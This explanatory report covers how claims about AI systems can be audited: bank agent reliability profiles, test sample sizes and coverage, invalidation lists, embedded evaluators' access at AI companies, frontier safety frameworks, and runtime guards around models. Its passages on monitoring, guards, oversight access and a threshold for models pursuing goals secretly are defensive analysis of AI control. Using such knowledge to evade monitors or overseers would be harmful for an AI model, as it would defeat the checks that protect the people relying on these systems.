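Each axis gets its own evidence level, and the lowest becomes the headline level. Suppose an outside assessor has tested the agent's actions and controls (3 and 3) and the bank has tested its domain (2), but the only evidence for its autonomy tier is a policy document (1). The headline level is min{1, 2, 3, 3} = 1. This prevents a bank from advertising an agent as "independently verified" based only on the axis that was easiest to verify.

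A separate label shows that an assessor has run the agent in a shared test environment with hidden scenarios. It lets buyers compare agents from different banks, but it doesn't raise the level, because a shared environment differs from the bank's own.

The levels grade the evidence, not the agent, so a Level 3 profile can describe a riskier agent than a Level 1 profile does. The form also has no required section for a hazard analysis. Hsu and colleagues leave the choice of safeguards to the bank and its regulators, and test only whether those safeguards exist and work. An auditor therefore needs separate evidence for the second part of the claim, that somebody looked for hazards throughout the envelope.

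### Checking that approval is real

The T2 rating depends on analysts reviewing the agent's recommendations. If analysts approve everything without reading it, the agent is in effect deciding alone, and Hsu and colleagues would reclassify it as T3 whatever its settings are. They suggest checking how long approvals take, how often analysts edit or reject a recommendation, and whether the screen shows exactly what the action will affect.

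As with approvals of Anthropic's coding agent, a low rejection rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. The draft's better test is to plant clearly wrong recommendations and see whether analysts catch them. The software blocks each planted action before it takes effect, so missing one does no harm.

Suppose a bank plants 60 wrong recommendations over a month and its analysts catch 33, or 55%. The true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 68%. The draft doesn't set a pass mark, because nobody has yet worked out which results should count as real review. It is also unknown whether people who catch planted errors also catch unusual real ones. Hsu and colleagues want protections for staff as well, since a manager could use the results to punish individuals.

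At T3, where the agent asks for help when it is unsure, the draft has testers measure the handover instead. They record whether the agent asked at the right moment, how long the person took to respond and to gain real control, and what the agent did in the meantime.

The skin-lesion company could also plant cases, using old photographs of confirmed cancers so that no patient would be waiting for the result. It could show the word "routine" after the doctor has saved a decision, then count how many doctors downgrade an urgent referral.

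### What the draft has yet to show

The alert-review profile is an illustration, and Hsu and colleagues report no results from real deployments. The first goal of their five-phase plan is for two institutions to describe the same agent in the same words, a basic requirement for a standard form. They would consider the second level worthwhile if testing showed the banks something they didn't expect, such as controls that exist only on paper.

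They list several other limitations. A profile describes an agent at one moment, but agents change. Banks have an incentive to classify their agents favourably, and they produce the evidence for the first two levels themselves. Nobody has settled what qualifies an independent assessor. The profile also leaves fairness, explainability and cybersecurity to other frameworks, so on its own it might not reveal that an agent treats one group of customers worse than another.

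Many banks now let staff build agents on a shared platform, and BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees do so. The draft proposes a profile of the platform that limits what any agent built there can do. This saves a lot of testing, but a single flaw in the platform undermines every profile that relies on it.

### How many cases to test

A floor such as "never invents a fact" sounds absolute, but a test can only show that the agent invented nothing in the cases tried. Suppose that a system fails with probability p and the cases are independent of each other. The chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

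p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

| Cases | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

If a company tests a tool on 300 cancers, 50 from each of the six skin types, and it misses none, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 1% for that mix of cases. For any one skin type, it can claim only about 6%. There is a fair chance that at least one of the six separate bounds is wrong, so to be 95% confident in all six at once, the company would have to quote about 9% for each. Showing a miss rate of at most 1% for each type separately would take about 1,800 cancers without a miss.

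The cases also have to be independent. Five photographs from each of 60 patients make 300 photographs, but if the tool tends to get all of a patient's photographs right or all of them wrong, the test provides little more evidence than 60 independent cases would. The bound is then close to 5%.

A test that allows no failures is also hard on good systems. To show a failure rate below 2%, a company needs 149 cases without a failure. A tool with a true rate of 1%, well within the limit, would pass that test only 22% of the time. A larger test can allow some failures. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a standard formula for its size:

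n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the limit, p is the rate the developer expects, α is the chance of rejecting a system that is as good as expected, and β is the chance of accepting one that fails at the limit. The z values come from the normal distribution, where z is 1.645 for a 5% chance. With p = 1%, p₀ = 2%, and α and β both at 5%, the test needs 1,552 cases, and the tool passes if it fails in no more than about 22 of them. An auditor should look at β first, because it is the chance of approving an unsafe system.

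### Coverage and real frequencies

Coverage is the share of the envelope's conditions that the tests include. Suppose the skin-lesion company divides its envelope into six skin types, three age groups and four parts of the body, which makes 72 combinations. Its test pictures include 54 of them, so its coverage is 75%. If the 18 missing combinations account for only 2% of patients, coverage weighted by patients is 98%.

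One of the missing combinations might be the darkest skin on the soles of the feet, where melanomas in people with dark skin often appear, so the weighted figure could be falsely reassuring. An auditor should ask for both figures and the list of gaps. Neither figure measures whether the tool passed the tests.

The mix of test cases also affects the average result. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a German customer would see 90.7% accuracy. Both testers could have reached that figure by weighting their results to match the real population.

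The skin-lesion company has the same problem. It has now collected the 200 cancers on the darkest skin that its test requires, all from specialist hospitals. The tool misses six of them, or 3%, which is within the 5% limit. But most of these cancers are advanced, and the tool rarely misses those:

| | Cancers tested | Missed | Share of such cancers in primary care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 160 | 2 (1.25%) | 40% |
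| Early | 40 | 4 (10%) | 60% |

Weighted for the mix of cases in primary care, the miss rate is 0.4 × 1.25% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.5%, which is over the limit. This estimate is rough because it depends mainly on 40 early cancers, for which the true miss rate could be from about 3% to 24%. The company keeps the dermatologist's review, rewrites the requirement to specify the mix of cases, and looks for more early cancers.

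With two kinds of cancer the weights are easy to find, but a full envelope can have thousands of combinations. Wiesbrock proposes a way to estimate them, with automatic trains as the example:

1. List the things that can occur and divide each property into classes, such as sharp and gentle curves.
2. Give each property its overall frequencies, from railway statistics if they exist.
3. State in simple terms how properties depend on each other, for example that faster lines tend to have gentler curves.
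4. Let an algorithm combine these into a Bayesian network, which gives a probability for every combination.
5. Draw test cases at random from the network, or use its probabilities to reweight existing results.

Each class should be narrow enough that the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within it. Nobody can fully check this in advance, and reweighting can't help with a class that has no test cases. Evidence for the method is still limited. Wiesbrock's railway model is deliberately simple, assumes equal frequencies for several properties and ignores how vehicles react to each other. The next step is a full trial on an AI system that compares the method with ordinary testing.

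A test set that matches real frequencies can also contain too few cases from rare groups. If 2% of patients have the darkest skin, a representative sample of 300 contains about six of them. Wiesbrock describes a train that may miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. If it misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million, the average for an evenly mixed population is almost exactly at the limit, even though the system fails one group 200 times as often as the other. The limit therefore has to apply to each group separately. Direct testing couldn't show such a rate, since it would take 300 million cases without a failure for each group.

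A company needs to test rare and dangerous conditions far more often than they occur, report the result for each condition, and use real frequencies only to calculate the overall rate.

### When the claim stops being valid

Evidence about one deployment may not apply to the next version. Hsu and colleagues set both of their example profiles to expire after one month, or sooner if something important changes. Each profile includes an invalidation list, which separates changes that void the claim, changes that need some retesting and changes that don't matter. A new domain, a more consequential kind of action, the removal of a critical control or a new model that could behave differently would normally void the claim.

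In another example, a bank uses an agent to sort out failed payments. When the vendor releases a new version of the model, the change matches an entry on the list, so the bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent. The risk committee sees the suspension the same day.

For the skin-lesion tool, the list might look like this:

| Change | Example | What the company has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
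| New model | The company retrains the tool on more pictures of dark skin | All accuracy tests, for every skin type, and the trial with doctors |
| New tool or permission | The software can now send referrals itself | The hazard search and the tests of the doctor's review |
| New population | The tool accepts patients under 18 | The hazard search and new accuracy tests for that age group |
| New setting | Pharmacies start using it | Tests of who reviews the output, and of how exits work there |

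Retraining needs the broadest retest because a change that helps one group can hurt another. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) judge that evidence about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, followed by evidence about logging and access controls, then evidence about who makes decisions.

A developer can save work by recording which safety requirements depend on which parts of the envelope. Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* describes a prototype that does this for automated vehicles. If a warehouse vehicle will be used on public roads, the software finds the affected requirements, and engineers re-examine only those. The software compares the two settings through shared concepts such as "humans at risk", which covers both warehouse staff and pedestrians. Fraunhofer, a German research institute that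 sells related services, gives no figures for how much work this saves. The method can miss a requirement if nobody recorded what that requirement depends on.

An invalidation list specifies when to stop relying on the evidence. The FDA's complementary arrangement for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan, specifies how a product may change. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, the tests each must pass, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Other significant changes go through the usual process.

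A bank writes its own invalidation list, and a new model normally suspends the claim until somebody retests. Under an FDA plan, the regulator has approved the retest in advance, so an update that passes can go straight to users. This is faster but works only for changes the manufacturer foresaw.

The skin-lesion company could use such a plan for its camera, because its envelope excludes every untested version of the camera's software. When an update appears, staff photograph 300 lesions with both the old and new versions. If no suggestion becomes less urgent, the company adds the new version to the envelope, with an upper bound of about 1% on how often the update causes that error. Otherwise, the clinics keep the old version while the company investigates.

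Some changes happen gradually. For example, a clinic's patients may become older on average, or its doctors may come to trust the tool more. A list of planned changes won't include these, so the company also needs to repeat its main measurements at regular intervals.

### Access and independence

An auditor can't check the five parts of the claim from published documents alone. Gomez and colleagues divide the information auditors need into four kinds: policies and organisation charts, internal reports and designs, interviews and incident records, and technical material such as logs and code. Internal auditors can see more of this information with less risk of leaks, but outsiders have more reason to doubt their independence. Khlaaf considers independence essential to an audit and notes that an established functional-safety standard includes it in the definition.

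AI companies began to offer deeper access in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as evaluators who would work inside the company. These evaluators study the risks of powerful models and how their developers manage them, which is a much broader task than auditing one tool in one envelope. But any auditor who depends on a company's cooperation faces similar questions about access.

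Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such access matters. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, when the company may already have been using earlier versions internally for a long time. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment, and testing the model alone won't reveal gaps in those procedures.

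The terms vary a lot. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes METR's, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the others.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
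| Team or duration | Six researchers | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Training, evaluations and internal use of models, within set rules | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in set categories, and METR may say whether it thinks them justified | Public reports, including on the limits of the work | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay unpublished |

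Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the programme with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

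Auditors need interviews because employees know about problems that the documents omit. At the skin-lesion clinics, the decision records showed a doctor's login, and an auditor would have had to ask to learn that nurses were using it.

METR's first assessment under closer access shows that even a generous arrangement has limits. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR then disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

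A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report. On December 4, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused, saying the missing material could help competitors. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The same day, the committee's chair asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, argued that a reason to withhold material from the public doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that examines AI risks. That seems right, and confidential access would suit other audits too. A regulator or a hospital could read the full evidence while the public gets a redacted version. OpenAI has agreed to a similar arrangement, in which a safety committee of the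 OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted version of Transluce's findings.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, there are too few of them, and Anthropic can withdraw their access at any time. METR discloses the social ties. The last objection is the most serious. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't send its examiners away. An evaluator without legal powers can still publish unwelcome findings, as METR did about the redactions, but it can't compel a company to produce a document or fix a problem.

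Auditors can at least report what evidence is missing. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. An Agent Reliability Profile would list the evidence for a fact as "absent" if the request for it was refused.

### Auditing the skin-lesion tool

A regional health service hires an auditor to check the company's claim. The health service pays, and the contract gives the auditor the right to visit any clinic without the company's approval. Hsu and colleagues designed their three levels for banks but suggest that other fields could adapt them, so the auditor applies them to the five parts of the claim:

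| Part of the claim | Evidence | Level | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The envelope matches real use | The auditor checks records from all 40 clinics and visits eight | 3 | Two of the eight still share logins |
| Hazards sought throughout | The company's own hazard table | 1 | No gaps on paper, but nobody has repeated the search |
| Mitigations work | The company's trial with doctors and its test on 200 cancers | 2 | The dermatologist's review has to stay |
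| Exits handled | The company's test of the monitor on 100 excluded pictures | 2 | It caught 90 |
| Tested system is the deployed one | The auditor compares the software on every clinic's machines with the tested version | 3 | Three clinics run an older version |

The headline level is 1 because of the hazard search. But the auditor's most urgent findings come from the two parts with the best evidence, where the claim was false. The company updates the three clinics that day and suspends the tool in the two that share logins until a doctor there makes every first decision.

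Raising the headline figure takes longer. The auditor asks a second team that has no connection to the company to search the same operating envelope for hazards before it sees the company's table. One hazard on the second team's list is that a nurse may photograph the wrong mole on a patient who has dozens.

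## Whether general-purpose models can be given an envelope

The skin-lesion tool does one job, so its company can describe where it should work in a short table. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and discuss a mole in the same afternoon, and nobody can list every condition it might meet. Khlaaf concludes that assessors should not try to evaluate such a model for everything at once. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

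1. A system's risk depends on what people use it for.
2. A general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to assess them all together.
3. Established safety practice doesn't attempt this. Aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs, never vehicles in general.
4. So each intended use of the model needs its own envelope and its own risk assessment.

This conclusion is useful in practice because a hospital that wants to use a chatbot for one task can assess it for that task now, without waiting for a way to evaluate it for every conceivable task.

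### Testing the premises

For most ordinary errors, the harm depends on the application. A chatbot that confuses two similar names does little harm when suggesting baby names, but could kill someone when reading prescriptions. Some abilities depend much less on the application. A model that can find flaws in software has that ability whether a company sells it as a coding assistant or a maths tutor. The application affects how easily users can reach the ability, but may not block it.

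The second premise can be defended even though Khlaaf's list has only 17 fields of application, few enough for a large developer to assess each one. "Human health" alone covers assessing skin lesions, setting insulin doses and warning of sepsis, which have different hazards, and customers keep inventing new uses. Testing a random sample of real conversations would fairly estimate the model's average performance but miss most of the rare failures.

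Bloomfield and Rushby repeat an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman in which two systems each fail about once in a million uses. The first has 100 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 million uses. The second has 100,000 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 billion uses. After a billion uses, the first system's developers will have seen practically all of its faults, while the second's will have seen only about 1%. If both teams fix every fault they have seen, the first system becomes safe and the second stays almost as dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby expect general-purpose models to resemble the second system.

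Even so, no assessment has to start from nothing. A model's tendency to invent facts is a hazard in legal briefs, school lessons and medical letters, so the developer can study it and share the results with every customer. Each customer then has to measure how often the model invents facts in the customer's own task and work out how much harm this does.

Aviation regulators certify engines separately from aircraft. The engine's maker shows that it works within stated limits, and the aircraft's maker shows that the aircraft keeps the engine within them. A general-purpose model that other companies build into their products is more like an engine than an aircraft, so the comparison supports assessing both the model and each product. It doesn't help with setting the limits, because an engine has one function and nobody yet knows how to write equivalent limits for a model with thousands.

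Khlaaf's premises therefore give good reason to assess each use separately. They don't show that separate assessments will find every danger.

### Dangers that separate envelopes can miss

Some abilities are dangerous before a model has any customers. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a critical capability as one that could create unprecedented ways to cause severe harm. There was no customer's envelope for Astra to assess, but a thief who copied the model could have used it to attack computer systems.

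A well-designed product can keep such abilities out of reach, for example by accepting only a few fixed requests. But those limits don't apply to a stolen model, or one that the developer has published for anyone to download, so somebody has to test the model itself. Khlaaf partly accepts this. In her 2023 comments to a US government agency, she wrote that testers should evaluate a language model's capabilities before anyone assesses its risks, because its abilities and ways of failing are not yet fully understood. But she recommended tests specific to an application, which could miss an ability that the application doesn't need.

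People who intend to misuse a model will ignore any statement of its purpose. Khlaaf's method can still account for them because it treats a threat as a possible kind of hazard. An assessor can list "a user lies about who they are" as a hazard and look for a mitigation, such as a spending cap, which limits dishonest users as much as honest ones. The method works less well when the harm depends on the user's purpose. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a request to rewrite some text might come from a non-native speaker who wants better English or from someone hiding plagiarism. The two requests can be identical, so a monitor that checks only the request can't distinguish them. An envelope is easier to enforce if it limits users, data and actions rather than motives.

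Harm can also build up across uses that are each acceptable. Suppose 2,000 companies deploy the same model, and each accepts a risk of one serious injury in ten years. Together they accept 200 injuries a year, although no single assessment shows that total. The injuries may also happen all at once, because one flaw in the shared model affects every company. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a general-purpose model should perhaps meet a higher standard than any single application built on it, even though it is harder to assess.

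Somebody could set a limit on the total harm from all deployments and divide it among them, as aviation engineers divide a system's allowance among its parts. This requires a party that can see all the deployments, usually the model's developer or the platform that hosts it. The method works only for harms that can be counted. For slow changes such as rising unemployment, Bloomfield and Rushby want public agencies and citizen groups to monitor the effects on society as a whole.

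Total risk can also grow from one model to the next. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many developers judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline rises with every release, each addition can look small while the overall risk keeps growing, a problem that separate envelopes do not address.

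An agent that picks its own tools raises a different difficulty because its setting can change during a task. Its envelope can still describe what it can reach, and the developer can treat any new tool as an exit from the envelope. A platform can also enforce a ceiling on every agent built there, as the MLCommons draft proposes for banks. Bloomfield and Rushby list poorly chosen tasks, misunderstood goals and a mistaken view of the surroundings among the ways agents fail. A ceiling limits the damage from all of these failures but doesn't prevent them.

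Limits on an agent's permissions are useful only if they are tight enough for somebody to assess what the agent can still do. An agent that may run any program on a company's servers is about as hopeless to assess as a general-purpose model across all its uses. The company can remove permissions until assessment is possible, but the agent will then be able to do less.

A developer often doesn't know what its customers do with a model. Ziosi and colleagues point out that customers adapt models and reuse them in other fields, which makes it hard to separate the producer from the user, and that there is no standard way to list which systems depend on which. Customers could write the envelope instead, but they would need the developer's test results and a warning before the model changes. Khlaaf wanted her categories to help organisations that use AI systems without having built them, and the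 EU AI Act moves a provider's duties to the customer in some cases.

When people use a chatbot at home, no such organisation is involved, so the developer is also the deployer. These users may ask about anything, and the developer has to decide which limits to set for all of them.

### How developers limit risk now

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, use three main kinds of limit. The table compares these limits with a ceiling that a platform enforces.

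| Limit | What it does | Is it easy to check a particular case? | Does it work as an envelope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Calls for stronger protections once a model can do something dangerous | Often not, because the thresholds are vague | No, it mostly describes the model and not its conditions of use |
| Access tier | Gives some users abilities that others can't use | Yes for the user's identity, less so for the topic | Partly |
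| Usage policy | Forbids certain uses | Only if the use is visible | Only where somebody enforces it |
| Platform ceiling | Blocks certain tools and actions | Yes | Yes for actions, but not for the quality of answers |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes capability thresholds as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require strong new mitigations. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold covers models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic's protections for such models include filters, exemptions for trusted users and security against theft.

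Two careful readers could disagree about whether a model's help is significant, so this threshold fails the basic test of a well-written envelope. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet say in advance, in much detail, which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its threshold for automated research is more concrete. For example, a model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

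Another of Anthropic's thresholds comes closer to an envelope because it depends on the deployment as well as the model. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals autonomously and in secret. The same model could cross this threshold inside an AI company, where it might influence how its successor is trained, but stay well below it in a recipe app.

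Most thresholds don't account for how a model is deployed. Ziosi and colleagues object that developers use capability, which shows that a harm is possible, as a stand-in for risk, often without considering the circumstances that make the harm more or less likely. US aviation guidance, by contrast, limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one per billion flight hours. Capability thresholds also work poorly for some harms, such as discrimination against job applicants, because a model needs no special ability to cause them.

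*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* includes new "tracked" capability levels, which trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. This gives the company more time to prepare protections, but the new levels still describe what the model can do rather than the conditions in which it is used.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

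Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most near zero on committing to look for risks that nobody had identified. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions, and phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development. The scores cover written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks since the scoring.

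Anthropic's revision made some of its limits depend on other companies. The company now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit unconditionally to following the industry-wide recommendations. Its reason is that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. Even if that is right, a limit that depends on competitors is a poor substitute for an envelope, because their actions don't change whether a system is safe under given conditions.

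### One model with different limits

Access tiers are closer to what Khlaaf proposed, because they treat deployments of the same model differently. IANS Research's *Anthropic Releases ‘Fable 5’ as Guardrailed Version of Mythos* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has the same underlying architecture as Mythos, which Anthropic at first restricted to a small group of organisations. When a Fable 5 user asks about a high-risk topic in cybersecurity or biology, the system either blocks the answer or sends the question to an older model. An answer from the older model probably serves many users better than a refusal would.

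Anthropic still limits access to the less restricted version. *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the model is available to organisations that have passed Anthropic's verification programmes. Anthropic outlined this kind of arrangement in 2024, in a plan that is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Under the plan, it would judge partners by their trustworthiness and by how beneficial their intended use was.

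An auditor can test parts of an access tier, such as whether an unverified user can reach the restricted version and how often the filters miss a dangerous request. However, the tier is a permissive envelope, meaning it allows whatever it doesn't exclude. It keeps most people from using a few dangerous abilities, but it doesn't show that the model is reliable at anything else. For example, a clinic can't infer from its access to Fable 5 that the model reads skin photographs correctly.

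Usage policies can cover many more situations, since a company only has to write a rule. OpenAI, for example, deals with the risk of political persuasion outside its framework of thresholds, partly by restricting the use of its tools for campaigning and lobbying. Without a way to detect violations, such a rule has the same weakness as the limits in Tesla's manual. Anthropic recognises this in its recommendations for the industry, which say that developers should restrict the model's behaviour or detect violations quickly, and make a strong case that users can't easily get around the measures.

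### Guards with very small envelopes

Bloomfield and Rushby agree with Khlaaf that nobody can properly assure a general-purpose model without knowing what it is for. They also question how much of a safety argument should rest on the model. They prefer to assume that the model will sometimes fail and to surround it with simpler components that engineers understand almost completely, whereas many developers try to make the model itself trustworthy through training and testing. Engineers have long done something similar when they use bought-in software of uncertain quality in critical systems.

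These simpler components are guards, which check the system while it runs and intervene when it breaks a rule. For example, an AI system might fly a drone that must stay within a certain area. A conventional navigation system tracks the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the drone crosses the boundary. The claim that the drone will stay in its area then depends on the guard, so it doesn't require the AI system to be predictable.

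This guard only needs to know the drone's position. A guard for a driverless car has to know where the pedestrians are, which usually takes machine learning, so the guard has the same weaknesses as the system it checks. Automatic emergency braking can work without machine learning, but it is abrupt and sometimes stops the car for no reason. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose using several guards, each for a very small operational design domain, or "micro-ODD":

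1. Divide driving into narrow sets of conditions, such as dense traffic and open highway.
2. Build a simple guard for each. In traffic, it could combine forward-looking radar with emergency braking. On the highway, it could look further ahead with cameras, interpret the pictures without AI, and control the car's speed.
3. Add a detector that recognises the current conditions and selects the matching guard.
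4. Add a separate safety system that does use AI and can react earlier and more smoothly, so that the simple guards rarely have to act.

The last step follows the practice of nuclear power stations, where one system runs the plant, another keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if the others fail. Only the shutdown system has to meet the highest standard.

With this design, a developer needs strong evidence only for a few small components, whose envelopes can be tested thoroughly. But the detector becomes critical, because mistaking a busy street for a highway would activate the wrong guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task looks simple enough that a reliable one is conceivable, but they report no trial. Guards also stop only the hazards their designers had in mind. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which emergency braking helped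 somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

An operating envelope may suit software agents better than cars. An agent has to call a tool before it can act, and the call shows which guardrail is needed, so no camera has to recognise the situation. For example, a refund triggers a check of the amount, and a change of address triggers a check of the customer's identity. Most of Hong and colleagues' guardrails worked this way.

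Free text is much harder to guard because no simple program can detect bad legal advice in a paragraph. The guard has to be another AI model, and Bloomfield and Rushby would place only modest confidence in it. They have even less confidence in guardrails built into the model, because if the model gets a situation wrong, its own guardrail will probably get it wrong in the same way. They ask developers to provide connections for customers' own external guards.

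The problem doesn't arise for some tasks because their results are easy to check. If a model proposes a delivery schedule and a reliable program confirms that no driver works too many hours, it doesn't matter how the model produced the schedule. Bloomfield and Rushby are pessimistic partly because they think language models have no explicit model of the world. They qualify that view themselves, and the case for external checks doesn't depend on it.

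### Dividing the work

The example of aircraft engines suggests how developers and their customers could share the work:

| Danger | Who should test for it | What they should test |
|---|---|---|
| An ability that is dangerous in any application, such as help with weapons | The model's developer, with outside evaluators | The model itself, with the tools and prompts that a capable attacker would use |
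| An error whose harm depends on the setting | The organisation that deploys the model | The whole deployment, inside its envelope and at the exits |
| Harm that adds up across deployments | The developer or platform, with a regulator | Total use and incidents across all customers |

This arrangement gives each task to someone who can do it. A clinic has no means of testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon, and it would make no sense for thousands of clinics to try. But the developer can't know how each clinic's nurses record patients' moles.

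The main difficulty is that some dangers arise only when a particular model is used in a particular setting. A model might seem harmless when it can only write text, but become dangerous once a customer connects it to a laboratory's ordering system. Developers should therefore state which tools and permissions they tested a model with. This statement would be the closest thing a model has to an engine's operating limits. Without it, the developer and the customer can each assume that the other has tested the model in its new setting. A customer that adds other tools or permissions should repeat the relevant tests or ask the developer to.

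Testing the model is also currently the weaker half of the arrangement. Bloomfield and Rushby note that assuring the most critical aircraft electronics typically costs more than developing them. AI developers use red teams, groups of people who try to make a model produce something harmful. Bloomfield and Rushby find these suitable for a first look at the danger of mass-casualty weapons but far from enough for assurance. The vague limits that Stelling and colleagues found make this worse, because an outsider can't tell which test result would stop a release.

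Khlaaf argued in 2023 that a general licence for AI systems would cover far too much ordinary software, and that most rules should instead follow the sector in which a system is used. That still seems right for errors in medicine, banking or transport. But sector rules don't cover a model with dangerous abilities and no customers, as Astra was in August. A small number of the most capable models probably need their own assessment, in addition to the assessment of each deployment.

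The skin-lesion company has to rely on this division when it decides to use a general-purpose language model to draft referral letters. The model is a new deployment, so it gets its own envelope:

| Attribute | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The doctor's saved decision and notes, and the patient's name and date of birth | Photographs, messages from patients |
| Output | A draft letter to a specialist | A diagnosis or advice on treatment |
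| Action | Show the draft to the doctor | Send the letter |
| Model | The version that the company has tested | Any other version |

An ordinary program fills in the patient's name, date of birth and urgency from the clinic's records, so the model can't change them. The model writes only the description of the lesion, which no simple program can check. In a test of 300 drafts, four contain a detail that isn't in the doctor's notes, so the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The doctor has to compare each draft with the notes before sending it.

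The company doesn't test whether the model could help someone make a weapon. But the notes field accepts any text, so a staff member could type a dangerous request into it. The company limits the length of the notes and otherwise relies on the developer's filters. Before signing the contract, it asks the developer for test results for the exact version it will use.
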